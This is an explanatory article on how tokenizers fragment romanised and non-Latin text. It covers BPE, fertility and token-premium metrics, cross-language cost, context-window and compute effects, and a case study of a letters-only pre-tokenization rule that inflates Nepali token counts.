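# How tokenizers fragment romanised and non-Latin text, and the effect on sequence length and model reliability

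## How a tokenizer cuts text into pieces

Language models read and write text as tokens, which come from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single letter or a single byte. A program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. Providers bill by the token, and a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at a time, so a sentence cut into more tokens costs more and leaves less room for other text.

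Developers have mostly built tokenizer vocabularies from English text, so common English words tend to have a token each. Tokenizers often split a word in another script into many tokens, which is called fragmentation. They often do the same to words in romanised text, which is text typed in Latin letters in a language that has a different native script, such as "paani" for the Hindi पानी ("water"). Researchers have good measurements showing that fragmentation lengthens the input and that longer inputs cost more, but they disagree about whether it also makes a model less reliable.

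### Why pieces and not words

A vocabulary of whole words can't cover all new text, which keeps introducing names, inflected forms and compounds. Neural translation systems of the mid-2010s typically had room for 30,000 to 50,000 words, and a system limited to whole words had to look up any others in a separate dictionary or fail to translate them. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) aimed to build a system that could handle any word outside its vocabulary. They examined 100 rare words from their German training text, including 56 compounds and 21 names, and most of the 100 seemed translatable from smaller parts.

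A system could instead read single letters or bytes, which would leave no word unknown but make sequences much longer. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) notes that the extra length adds a good deal of computation in training and in use. Subword pieces are a compromise between these small units and whole words. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "dogs". If the tokenizer cuts it into "dog" and "s", the model can reuse what it has learned about "dog" but has to combine the two pieces to form the plural. A separate token for "dogs" removes that step but takes up a place in the vocabulary.

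### Byte-pair encoding, step by step

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) is the usual way to choose which pieces go into the vocabulary. Philip Gage published it in 1994 as a method of data compression, and Sennrich and colleagues adapted it to words. The version now common starts with a vocabulary of 256 tokens, one for each possible byte (the numbers from 0 to 255 in which computers store text). The algorithm counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and adds that token to the vocabulary. Each joining is called a merge, and the algorithm repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose.

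Suppose the whole training text consists of "rain" seven times, "pain" five times and "pin" three times. Each of these letters is one byte. Four merges go as follows:

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | Runner-up | The three words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i + n | 15 | a + i (12) | r·a·in, p·a·in, p·in |
| 2 | a + in | 12 | r + a (7) | r·ain, p·ain, p·in |
| 3 | r + ain | 7 | p + ain (5) | rain, p·ain, p·in |
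| 4 | p + ain | 5 | p + in (3) | rain, pain, p·in |

The vocabulary now has 260 entries: the 256 bytes plus "in", "ain", "rain" and "pain". The rarest word, "pin", still takes two tokens.

The tokenizer splits new text into bytes and applies the merges in the order it learned them, without counting pairs again. For "rain", the first merge gives r·a·in, the second r·ain and the third "rain", a single token. The word "paani" starts as p·a·a·n·i, whose neighbouring pairs are p+a, a+a, a+n and n+i. The first merge joins i+n, but "paani" has those letters in the opposite order. None of the four merges applies, so the word stays at five tokens, one per letter.

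Real vocabularies are far larger. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) lists sizes from 50,257 for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to 262,145 for Google's Gemma 3 (2025). With that many merges, "paani" would be unlikely to split into single letters. But the merges still come from whatever was frequent in the training text, so a common English misspelling can get its own token when an everyday Hindi word does not. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokenizer trained on web pages is more likely to have a single token for the typo "teh" than one trained on carefully edited text.

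The WordPiece algorithm also merges pieces, but it picks the merge that most raises the likelihood of the training text. The Unigram algorithm instead starts with a very large set of candidate pieces and discards those whose removal least worsens the fit to the training text.

### Bytes, scripts and the first split

The number of bytes in a word depends on its script. UTF-8, the standard encoding for text on the web, uses one byte for a plain Latin letter and three for a Devanagari character. Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Nepali, is an abugida, which means it writes vowels as marks attached to consonants, as most scripts of India do. A computer represents पानी as four code points (entries in Unicode, the universal list of characters), two of which are vowel signs.

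| Code point | प | ा | न | ी |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | consonant p | vowel sign ā | consonant n | vowel sign ī |
| UTF-8 bytes (in hexadecimal) | E0 A4 AA | E0 A4 BE | E0 A4 A8 | E0 A5 80 |

That makes twelve bytes, compared with five for "paani". The toy vocabulary has no merge for any of them, so पानी becomes twelve tokens. A tokenizer with some Hindi in its training text would soon merge E0 and A4, which begin three of the four code points, and this merge alone would reduce the count to nine. With enough Hindi, it would also form tokens for whole characters, syllables and words. Gubler found that on Hindi web text, a GPT-2 token covered 1.7 bytes on average, less than one Devanagari character, while a Gemma 3 token covered 9.3 bytes, or about three characters.

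Tokenizers that start from characters instead of bytes need a way to encode characters absent from their training text. Byte fallback does this by keeping all 256 single bytes in the vocabulary, so an unfamiliar character becomes a short run of byte tokens instead of an "unknown" marker that loses the character's identity.

Before merging, most tokenizers split the text into chunks by a fixed rule, usually at spaces and punctuation. This step is called pre-tokenization, and merges cannot cross chunk boundaries. Sennrich and colleagues already kept merges inside words, for efficiency. Under such a rule, "New York" cannot be a single token, however often it occurs. The choice of rule matters more for some languages than for others. A rule that allows only letters in a chunk cuts Indic words at their vowel signs, a fault that *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) examines. *Explaining and Mitigating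 Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) reports that removing the split at spaces substantially reduced the differences between languages in tokens per text.

Romanised text avoids the three-byte characters, though people probably romanise because of their keyboards. Altıntaş and colleagues test Pinyin, the standard romanisation of Mandarin, because it is part of daily communication but rare in training data. They also test Turkish typed on English keyboards, where "ş" becomes "s". Keyboards are probably also a large part of why people romanise Hindi and Nepali, since "paani" is quicker to type than पानी on a phone that offers Latin letters first.

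Whether romanising saves tokens depends on the tokenizer's vocabulary. In *Fewer Words, Not Fewer Tokens*, Sharma (2026) found that the GPT-2 tokenizer used 12.49 tokens per word for Sanskrit in Devanagari and 3.97 in a Latin transliteration with one letter per sound. Romanising brings no such saving if the vocabulary already covers Devanagari well. Everyday romanisation is also less consistent than Sharma's because it has no standard spelling, so the same word can be written "paani" or "pani" and may get different tokens.

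### The measures and where they mislead

Fertility is the average number of tokens per word:

$$\text{fertility} = \frac{\text{tokens in the text}}{\text{words in the text}}$$

Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, has a minimum of 1, when every word is a single token. *Beyond Fertility* (Nayeem, Alqahtani and colleagues, 2025) reports values between 1.22 and 1.27 for six current tokenizers on English news. Chinese and Thai put no spaces between words, so their fertility depends on how words are defined. The same paper reports 1.82 to 2.40 tokens per word for Chinese news. Gubler instead measures tokens per character in these scripts, and gets 0.67 for Chinese with the tokenizer of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, and 0.37 for Thai with Gemma 3. Thai has the lowest of these figures, but they do not show that it is the best served of the three languages.

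Languages with long words raise a different problem, because few words in the denominator push fertility up even when the text as a whole is short. The token premium avoids this by comparing whole texts with the same content:

$$\text{token premium} = \frac{\text{tokens for the text in language } L}{\text{tokens for the same text in English}}$$

Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, made comparisons of this kind on translations of the same text, and later work often uses their term, parity. Some authors compute a "premium" differently. *The African Language Tax* (2026) divides the fertility of a language by the fertility of English and reads the result as the extra cost of the same meaning. With $N$ for tokens and $W$ for words, that ratio is

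$$\frac{N_L / W_L}{N_{en} / W_{en}} = \frac{N_L}{N_{en}} \times \frac{W_{en}}{W_L}$$

which equals the token premium only if both versions have the same number of words. They seldom do. In Sharma's 1,012 parallel sentences the English has 21,901 words, the Sanskrit 16,975 and the Hindi 25,643. Dividing fertilities therefore overstates the Sanskrit premium by 29 percent and understates the Hindi one by about 15 percent. Sharma's measured premium for Sanskrit, under three widely used tokenizers with vocabularies of 200,000 or more, was 1.774 to 2.187.

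Measuring the token premium requires parallel text. Translations tend to run longer than originals, so a test set written in English and translated into other languages somewhat overstates their premiums. The premium is also relative to English, so a tokenizer that splits English badly can have a low premium even if it uses more tokens for every language.

Averages hide how the cutting is spread over words. Take two tokenizers that both have a fertility of 1.5. One may cut every second word in two, and the other may cut one word in eight into five pieces and leave the rest alone. The share of words split tells them apart:

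$$\text{share split} = \frac{\text{words that take two or more tokens}}{\text{all words}}$$

Here the values are 0.5 and 0.125. *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2020) reports this share alongside fertility because fertility measures how aggressively a tokenizer splits words, while the share measures how often it splits them. The share counts a word split into two pieces the same as one split into twelve, and it has the same problem as fertility with scripts that have no spaces.

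Nayeem and colleagues turn the share around and compute it on a word list instead of running text. Their single-token retention rate (STRR), for a list of $n$ words, is

$$\text{STRR} = 100 \times \frac{\text{listed words that are a single token}}{n}$$

The STRR evaluation used 1,000 common words and their translations. The six tokenizers kept the great majority of the English words whole, and Hindi had the lowest rate under all six. Chinese scored well on STRR but had the highest fertility of the four languages measured for fertility, so the two measures can give opposite results. STRR is easy to interpret, and developers can use it to find words to add. But it gives the thousandth word on the list the same weight as the first, and it leaves out rarer vocabulary. A list of dictionary forms will also overstate how well a tokenizer handles a language whose words mostly appear with endings.

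All these measures need only a tokenizer and some text. Bits per byte concerns the model. For each token, the model assigns a probability $P$ to the token that actually comes next, and $-\log_2 P$ is the surprise in bits. The older measure, perplexity, averages the surprise over the $n$ tokens of a text, and bits per byte divides the same total by the number of bytes $b$:

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log_2 P(t_i)} \qquad \text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{b}\sum_i \log_2 P(t_i)$$

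Each $P(t_i)$ takes the preceding tokens into account. Suppose two models each need 60 bits in total for the same 60-byte sentence, but one splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 20. They predict the sentence equally well, at 1.0 bits per byte, yet the first has a perplexity of $2^6 = 64$ and the second has a perplexity of $2^3 = 8$. Splitting text into more tokens makes a model look better, so perplexity cannot compare models with different tokenizers.

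However, bits per byte fails as a comparison across scripts. If a model needs 60 bits for both a sentence and its Hindi translation, and the translation fills 150 bytes, the score drops to 0.4 even though the model understands the Hindi no better. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) tested this on small models for ten languages and found a rank correlation of −0.94 between the length of a language's text in bytes and its bits per byte. It recommends comparing languages by the total surprise over sentences with the same meaning, without normalising the total.

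Within one language, that paper accepts bits per byte as a fair way to compare tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, do not. Their argument begins with a model that has learned nothing and gives each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. Every token then costs $\log_2 V$ bits, and

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \log_2 V$$

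A larger vocabulary lowers the first factor and raises the second, and the two changes do not cancel. In untrained models, bits per byte was best at a vocabulary of about 24,000 on English web text, 504 on Hindi and 117,000 on Russian. These figures cannot be used to correct results from trained models, but they do make a small difference in bits per byte between two tokenizers hard to interpret by itself. Schaeffer and Koyejo also compared bits per byte with scores on four benchmarks for grammar, mathematics and code, using one network design that Meister had trained with 85 different tokenizers. The strongest correlation was −0.30, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in benchmark scores.

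## The same sentences in 200 languages

To measure token premiums, most researchers use FLORES-200, a set of sentences from Wikinews, Wikivoyage and Wikibooks that professionals translated into about 200 languages. Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4's tokenizer needed about 1.6 times as many tokens for Italian as for English, and 2.6 times as many for Bulgarian. The widest gap across all the tokenizers and languages they examined was roughly fifteenfold. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, 2023) compared costs across 22 languages and found that speakers of many of them paid more and got poorer results, often in regions where people could least afford the service.

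### From 13 tokens to 78

The most recent broad comparison is a September 2026 report from the Coalition for Language Equity in AI Research (CLEAR), an interdisciplinary group that wants AI systems to represent neglected languages better (LILT, *Introducing CLEAR*, 2026). In the report, one sentence takes 13 tokens in English, 26 in Malayalam (a language of southern India) and 78 in Amharic (the most widely used language of Ethiopia), which is twice the English count for Malayalam and six times for Amharic. Across 200 languages, the highest count reached 17 times the lowest in one model.

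A tokenizer with no merges for a script would produce a gap about that large. In Sharma's set of 1,012 parallel sentences, the English versions average 21.6 words, or about 26 tokens at 1.22 tokens per word. Suppose a translation has 150 characters, each taking three bytes in UTF-8. A tokenizer that cannot join any of those 450 bytes produces 450 tokens, about 17 times the English count. A byte-level tokenizer never produces more than one token per byte, which limits the gap, and the worst-served languages are probably close to that limit.

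Differences among widely used languages are smaller. News reports give different ranges for the 20 languages most used on the internet. IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article in the magazine Rest of World, puts the highest token count at 1.5 to 5 times the lowest.

### Script and number of speakers

CLEAR argues that the premium depends on a language's script as well as on how many people speak it or how much of it is online. IT之家's account of the paper gives the example of Asturian, a Romance language of northern Spain. Asturian has few speakers and does not appear in Common Crawl, the large public archive of web pages from which developers take much of their training text. Tokenizers still handle it well because it uses the Latin alphabet and shares many letter sequences with Italian and other Romance languages that are in the archive. A tokenizer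 can reuse the merges it learned from those languages, but it has no such merges to reuse for a language with an isolated script.

*The African Language Tax* provides data for checking this argument, covering 11 tokenizers and 22 languages, 20 of them African. With the GPT-5 tokenizer, English takes 1.22 tokens per word and the median African language takes 2.29. The highest figure is 10.87, for N'Ko, a West African language written in an alphabet of the same name. The table gives tokens per word for a few of the languages.

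| Language | Script | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Llama 4 | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| Hausa | Latin | 2.14 | 1.65 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 2.12 |
| Wolof | Latin | 2.08 | 1.85 | 1.90 | 1.91 | 2.09 |
| Yoruba | Latin | 3.14 | 2.26 | 2.64 | 2.55 | 2.93 |
| Zulu | Latin | 3.58 | 2.75 | 3.16 | 3.18 | 3.59 |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 11.92 | 8.97 | 3.74 | 3.04 | 6.45 |
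| N'Ko | N'Ko | 10.87 | 10.87 | 10.87 | 10.73 | 7.47 |

Amharic has several times as many speakers as Wolof, but the GPT-5 tokenizer cuts an Amharic word into almost five times as many pieces. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between N'Ko and Bambara, because the two are closely related and Bambara uses Latin letters. Bambara takes 2.41 tokens per word with the GPT-5 tokenizer, less than a quarter of the N'Ko figure. The study's planned comparison of Hausa in Latin and Arabic letters would have held the language fixed, but no suitable parallel text existed.

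The Amharic row also shows that script alone does not determine the token count. The text is the same in every column, but the count falls from 11.92 to 3.04 because the developers' training text produced different numbers of vocabulary entries for Ethiopic letters. Total vocabulary size does not explain the difference either. Gemma 4 and Aya Expanse, a multilingual model from the company Cohere, both have around 260,000 entries, but Aya needs 9.84 tokens for an Amharic word. Qwen 3 has only about 152,000 entries, yet it is the only one of the eleven tokenizers with a noticeably lower count for N'Ko. The other ten have nearly identical N'Ko counts, between 10.73 and 10.87, although different companies built them from different text. This is most likely because they have almost no merges for N'Ko and split it into single bytes, two for each letter.

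OpenAI doubled the vocabulary from about 100,000 entries in the GPT-4 tokenizer to 200,000 in the GPT-5 tokenizer. With the larger vocabulary, the same sentences took between a fifth and a third fewer tokens in Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu, and a quarter fewer in Amharic, but no fewer in N'Ko.

Within the Latin-script group, long words probably account for part of the differences, since a Zulu word may correspond to a whole English phrase. European languages show the same effect. Ovcharov's 2026 measurement of 25 European languages, which *The African Language Tax* took as its model, found about 1.2 tokens per word for English and 3.1 for Greek and Maltese. Romance languages had 1.5 to 1.7, Germanic ones 1.7 to 1.9 and Slavic ones 2.2 to 2.5. Uralic languages, which include Finnish, were among the highest, at more than twice the English rate. In counts of whole texts, reported in the next part,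 Finnish took only 1.56 to 2.00 times as many tokens as English. The two measurements used different models, so they aren't strictly comparable, but much of the gap between them probably arises because Finnish expresses in one word what English says in several.

The fertility ratios in *The African Language Tax*, 7.36 for Amharic and 8.92 for N'Ko with the GPT-5 tokenizer, are therefore only rough estimates of the token premiums. If Amharic translations have fewer words than the English originals, 7.36 is too high. CLEAR's example sentence has a premium of 6, which suggests that 7.36 is too high, but this is only one sentence.

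The choice of text seems to matter much less. *The African Language Tax* reports a correlation of 0.9998 between its results on FLORES and on a second collection, SIB-200. That is weak evidence, because SIB-200 consists largely of FLORES sentences. A separate set of news translations is a better test, and the correlation there was 0.998 over 12 languages. Results for individual languages still shifted a little. Yoruba, for example, rose from 1.85 times the English figure on FLORES to 2.05 on the news translations.

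### Counts on the newest models

Tokenizers change less often than models do. The software developer Willison describes an experiment by William Liu, who sent 31 test texts to seven OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to the GPT-6 family. The token counts matched for every text and totalled 44,794 for each model. The experiment didn't include GPT-5, so it doesn't prove that GPT-5 used the same tokenizer, but GPT-6.1, like GPT-5, has a vocabulary of about 200,000 entries. The GPT-5 token counts for African languages therefore probably still apply to OpenAI's models of late 2026.

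For *The Nordic token tax* (2026), Klang co-founder Silfverström sent about 3,000 parallel sentences in five languages to twelve of the newest commercial models, from nine developers, and recorded how many tokens each provider billed. The premiums below compare total tokens for the FLORES sentences.

| Model | Swedish | Norwegian | Danish | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.39 | 1.56 |
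| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.32 | 1.37 | 1.38 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.61 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.69 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.87 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1.68 | 1.66 | 1.73 | 2.00 |

These are rich countries whose languages use Latin letters and have a large presence online, yet the premium is still at least 32 percent. It was slightly lower on news text, with a minimum of 29 percent for Swedish. Claude Opus 5.5 has the lowest premium of the six models for Swedish but only the fourth lowest for Finnish, so a developer can't assume that a ranking for one language holds for another.

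Silfverström also compared the lengths of the translations. The Swedish and Norwegian texts match the English in number of characters to within 0.2 percent, while the Danish is 3 percent longer and the Finnish 6 percent. The extra tokens for Swedish therefore come almost entirely from the vocabulary. Viking, an open model from 2024 built for Nordic languages, needs only about 5 percent more tokens for Swedish than for English. The French company Mistral does no better on Swedish than its American competitors. Its vocabulary has about 50 percent more entries with French letters such as "é" and "ç" than OpenAI's, but about the same number with "å", "ä" or "ö".

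For Amharic, the increase in token count over English may be much larger with Mistral's models. Mistral Large 4 uses a tokenizer called Tekken, and *The African Language Tax* found that the version in earlier Mistral models took 11.94 tokens per Amharic word. If Mistral has not changed the vocabulary since, Amharic takes about as many tokens relative to English as it did with GPT-4.

### Price and waiting time

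Providers usually charge more per token for output than for input, but both parts of the bill are six times as high for a user who writes and reads in a language with a premium of 6. *The African Language Tax* calculates the annual bill for a chat service that handles a million queries a month, at GPT-5 prices of \$2.50 per million input tokens and \$10 per million output tokens. The service would cost about \$183,000 in English, \$339,000 in Yoruba and \$1.35 million in Amharic.

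The absolute sums are high because the calculation assumes 1,000 words in each query and 1,000 in each reply, far more than most people type into a chat. It also gives every language the same 1,000 words, so it shares the weakness of the ratio it uses. Finally, it assumes that all the text is in the user's language, but developers often write the standing instructions to the model in English, and the provider bills for those with every query. Suppose the instructions take 1,500 tokens, and in English the user's message takes 100 and the reply 200. At the same prices, the exchange costs 0.60 cents. If the message and reply take six times as many tokens in another language, the exchange costs 1.73 cents, or 2.9 times as much. Many providers discount repeated instructions, which makes the English part cheaper and moves the ratio back up towards 6.

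The choice of model can affect cost more than the language does. The same Amharic service would cost about \$49,500 a year on Gemma 4, about 1/27 of the GPT-5 bill. Gemma's tokenizer reduces the cost by a factor of about 3, and its lower prices reduce it by a further factor of 9. This comparison doesn't measure whether Gemma 4 would do the job as well.

A weakening local currency adds to the cost without changing the premium. Between January 2024 and June 2026, the price of a dollar rose from about 900 Nigerian naira to 1,360, which raised any dollar bill by 51 percent for a Nigerian company, whatever language its customers used. Falling token prices lower the bill. The head of the company Maya Research, quoted by IT之家, expects cheaper tokens to ease the direct effect of the cost differences but thinks closing the gap itself will take better tokenizer design.

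The time a model takes to write a reply also rises in proportion to the number of tokens, because it generates them one at a time. At 100 tokens per second, a 100-word reply takes 1.2 seconds in English and 10.9 seconds in N'Ko. The delay before the first word appears grows less noticeably, because the model processes input tokens in parallel.

### How much fits in the window

A model's limit on tokens, called its context window, has to hold the conversation so far and any documents the user supplies. With the GPT-5 tokenizer, a window of 128,000 tokens holds the following amounts of text, according to *The African Language Tax*:

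| Language | Words in 128,000 tokens | Share of the English figure |
|---|---|---|
| English | 105,108 | 100% |
| Hausa | 77,821 | 74.0% |
| Yoruba | 56,680 | 53.9% |
| Zulu | 46,565 | 44.3% |
| Amharic | 14,272 | 13.6% |
| N'Ko | 11,781 | 11.2% |

The last column probably understates how much content fits for Zulu and Amharic, since their words tend to carry more meaning than English ones. Even so, only a few chapters fit in Amharic or N'Ko where a long novel would fit in English.

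The context window limit matters for long conversations and for systems that look up documents and paste them into the input, while a short question and answer will fit regardless of language. In an IT之家 article, a co-founder of Activate AI, an Indian investment fund, gives the example of tutoring. A good teacher remembers a pupil's earlier mistakes and which explanations the pupil has already heard. If that history fills the window sooner in one language, the software has to drop part of it sooner, and the teaching gets worse. Larger windows make this rarer but don't change the ratio of token counts between languages.

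### Whether twice the tokens means four times the computation

Attention, the part of a language model that compares each token with the others, has four times as many pairs to compare when the number of tokens doubles. But attention is only part of the model's work, and a small part for texts of ordinary length. Some writers on tokenization overstate the increase for such texts by arguing that all computation grows with the square of the token count, so that five times the tokens requires 25 times as much.

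The rest of the work consists of multiplying each token's representation, a list of $d$ numbers, by the model's weights. The number $d$ is called the width. A standard layer has about $12d^2$ weights, and each costs one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes $24d^2$ operations. In attention, comparing one token with $n$ others takes about $2nd$ operations, and combining the results takes another $2nd$. Relative to the rest, attention therefore costs

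$$\frac{4nd}{24d^2} = \frac{n}{6d}$$

and the computation for a whole text of $n$ tokens, per layer, is

$$C(n) = 24\,d^2 n\left(1 + \frac{n}{6d}\right)$$

The first term in the brackets grows in proportion to the number of tokens, and only the second produces the square. For a width of 4,096, which is typical of a model with seven or eight billion weights, doubling the tokens has these effects:

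| Tokens before doubling | Attention relative to the rest | Increase in computation |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.008 | 2.02 times |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 2.15 times |
| 24,576 | 1.00 | 3.00 times |
| 64,000 | 2.60 | 3.45 times |

At 2,000 tokens, about three pages of English, doubling the token count multiplies the compute by 2.15. The increase approaches fourfold only for very long inputs. The formula overestimates the compute for most language models, in which each token attends only to those before it. Accounting for this halves the attention term and lowers the figure at 2,000 tokens to 2.08. Attention also takes up a smaller share of the compute in wider models at the same length. Some models restrict attention in certain layers to nearby tokens, which keeps the increase closer to double. Others use only some of their weights for each token, which makes attention a larger share of the total.

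The claim doesn't hold for training either. Developers usually cut training text into sequences of a fixed length, so if a language needs twice the tokens for the same content, it fills twice as many sequences and the computation doubles.

When a large premium applies to a long input, computation rises by well over the premium itself. For a text of 2,000 English tokens and a premium of 8.92, the N'Ko figure, the formula gives an increase of 14.2 times, though this is still far below the premium's square, which is about 80. For a text of 200 English tokens, the increase is 9.5 times. As long as providers charge a flat price per token, the cost of any extra computation comes out of their margin and does not reach the customer directly.

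### Energy

Researchers at the University of Michigan found that a language model can use up to 15 times more energy in some languages than in others. Differences in token counts could produce a gap that large. If energy use is proportional to computation, the formula gives a 15-fold increase for a premium of about 9.3 on a text of 2,000 English tokens, or about 13.6 on a text of 200. Premiums in that range occur for the worst-served languages.

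A press article, *AI Is More Expensive And Uses More Energy For Languages Besides English* (Madgula, 2026), attributes the extra energy used for these languages to scripts such as Bengali and Devanagari, where characters combine and change form. But the font produces the change of form on the screen, and the tokenizer receives the same code points whatever shape the characters take.

With current vocabularies of 200,000 entries or more, the premiums for these scripts are modest. Sharma measured at most 2.187 for Sanskrit, which uses Devanagari. For a text of 2,000 English tokens, that means about 2.4 times the computation. If a model used 15 times the energy for a Devanagari language, a premium of this size would explain only a small part of the difference. The model might have an older or smaller vocabulary, or it might produce longer answers because it handles the language badly and repeats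 itself, which adds tokens even if the tokenizer splits each word efficiently.

Energy per token can also vary. Providers process many requests together, which spreads the energy for reading the model's weights from memory over all of them. Longer sequences take up more memory, so fewer requests fit into a batch and each accounts for a larger share of that energy. To separate the effect of token count from that of energy per token, a researcher can divide the measured energy by the number of tokens. If the result is the same in every language, the token count explains the whole difference in energy. Having the model process the same translated text in each language, which fixes the length of the answer in advance, would then show how much of the difference comes from the tokenizer and how much from what the model writes.

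## Why Nepali stayed above four tokens a word

*Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, by Sajal Regmi, Siddhartha Pudasaini and Chetan Phakami Pun of Karela Technologies, describes a tokenizer they built for English and Nepali that used about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word. The pre-tokenization rule caused this by cutting Nepali words at their vowel signs before merging began. More training text in a language normally gives a tokenizer more merges for it, and so fewer tokens per word. The three relied on this and twice raised the share of Nepali in the training text, but the figure did not change either time.

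### A word rule for letters only

The rule dates from GPT-2 and is a regular expression, a pattern that a program matches against text from left to right. The part for words, `\p{L}+`, matches one or more characters that Unicode classes as letters. Other parts match numbers and spaces, and a catch-all matches any run of remaining characters, which in English are mostly punctuation.

English vowels are letters, so the rule keeps English words whole. Unicode classes Devanagari vowel signs as combining marks, a separate category from letters. The classification is reasonable, since a vowel sign can't stand on its own. But under the letters-only rule a word ends at its first vowel sign, and the sign itself goes to the catch-all for punctuation. The word नेपाली (nepālī, "Nepali") has six code points and ends up in six chunks:

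| Code point | Character | Unicode class | Effect of the letters-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| U+0928 | न (na) | letter | starts a word |
| U+0947 | े (e) | mark | ends the word, forms its own chunk |
| U+092A | प (pa) | letter | starts a new word |
| U+093E | ा (ā) | mark | ends the word, forms its own chunk |
| U+0932 | ल (la) | letter | starts a new word |
| U+0940 | ी (ī) | mark | ends the word, forms its own chunk |

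The fix is to allow marks as well as letters in a word. This changes the pattern to `[\p{L}\p{M}]+` and keeps नेपाली in one chunk. Regmi and colleagues used this rule in the *Arkios Tokenizer*, which has 65,536 entries. One of its longest Nepali tokens is पूर्वप्रधानमन्त्री ("former prime minister"). The letters-only rule would cut that word into 14 chunks because the word contains three vowel signs and four viramas (marks that remove a consonant's built-in vowel).

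According to Chaudhary (2026) in *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer*, a user had already proposed this repair to OpenAI in 2024, in a bug report on the company's tokenizer software. The tokenizer OpenAI released with GPT-4o that year also allows marks inside words.

### The floor under the token count

Researchers call the chunks pre-tokens. Write $P(s)$ for the pre-tokens of a text $s$ and $T(s)$ for its tokens. For any BPE tokenizer that merges only inside pre-tokens,

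$$|T(s)| \geq |P(s)|$$

so a text has at least as many tokens as pre-tokens. The proof is short. Before merging, every pre-token consists of at least one byte and so of at least one token. A merge replaces two neighbouring tokens in the same pre-token with one, which can never reduce a pre-token to less than one token. No merge joins tokens from different pre-tokens. Every pre-token therefore still has at least one token at the end, whatever the training text and however large the vocabulary.

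Without training a tokenizer, a developer can find the lowest fertility a rule permits by running the rule on some text and dividing the number of pre-tokens by the number of words. On the Nepali sentences of FLORES-200, this minimum is 4.67 tokens per word under the letters-only rule and 1.14 under the repaired one. *Preserving Morphemes* (Shrestha and Pradhan, 2026) reports a lower fertility of 4.40 with the letters-only rule, presumably because it was measured on Nepali web text and the minimum depends on the text.

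Regmi and colleagues then repeated their original attempt systematically. They trained tokenizers with 65,536 entries on 2,000 MB of English and Nepali, varying the Nepali share from 5 to 95 percent under each rule. These are the tokens per Nepali word:

| Share of Nepali | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters-only rule | 4.84 | 4.79 | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.76 |
| Repaired rule | 1.97 | 1.70 | 1.58 | 1.51 | 1.47 |

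Across the whole range, fertility changed by 1.7 percent under the letters-only rule and by 33.9 percent under the repaired one. Regmi and colleagues propose a general test based on this result: if more data doesn't change a figure, developers should look for a constraint earlier in the process. Here the constraint is the letters-only rule, because the fertility of 4.76 is within 2 percent of the lowest value that rule permits. The lack of improvement alone would not identify the rule as the cause, since any tokenizer stops improving once it has enough text.

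### Five pairs of tokenizers

The 50 percent column compares two tokenizers trained on the same text with the same vocabulary size and settings but different word rules. The repaired rule cut Nepali from 4.78 to 1.58 tokens per word, a factor of 3.03. Regmi and colleagues trained four more pairs the same way, choosing the languages in advance to cover a wide range of floors.

| Language | Floor, letters-only | Measured, letters-only | Floor, repaired | Measured, repaired | Rise in English tokens per word |
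|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.30 | 3.36 | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.6% |
| Bengali | 4.65 | 4.73 | 1.15 | 1.50 | 2.2% |
| Nepali | 4.67 | 4.78 | 1.14 | 1.58 | 2.1% |
| Tamil | 6.76 | 6.85 | 1.19 | 1.77 | 2.2% |
| Malayalam | 7.34 | 7.48 | 1.26 | 2.11 | 2.4% |

With the letters-only rule, every tokenizer came within 2.2 percent of its floor, so the floor predicts the result well when the training text contains plenty of the language. With the repaired rule, fertility stayed 18 to 67 percent above the floor, because the limit was now how many whole words the vocabulary could hold. The gains would be smaller for a general-purpose tokenizer, whose training text would never be half Malayalam. They would still be large for Nepali, which reached 1.97 tokens per word when it made up 5 percent of the training text.

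Keeping Nepali words whole raises the English token count only because the two languages compete for vocabulary entries. Both rules split English into identical pre-tokens, but whole Nepali words add candidate merges, which displace some English ones. In the Nepali pair, English rose from 1.276 to 1.303 tokens per word, or 2.1 percent. The increase was only 0.25 percent when Nepali made up 5 percent of the training text, and 11 percent when it made up 95 percent. A larger vocabulary would presumably reduce it.

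### Changing the unit instead of the rule

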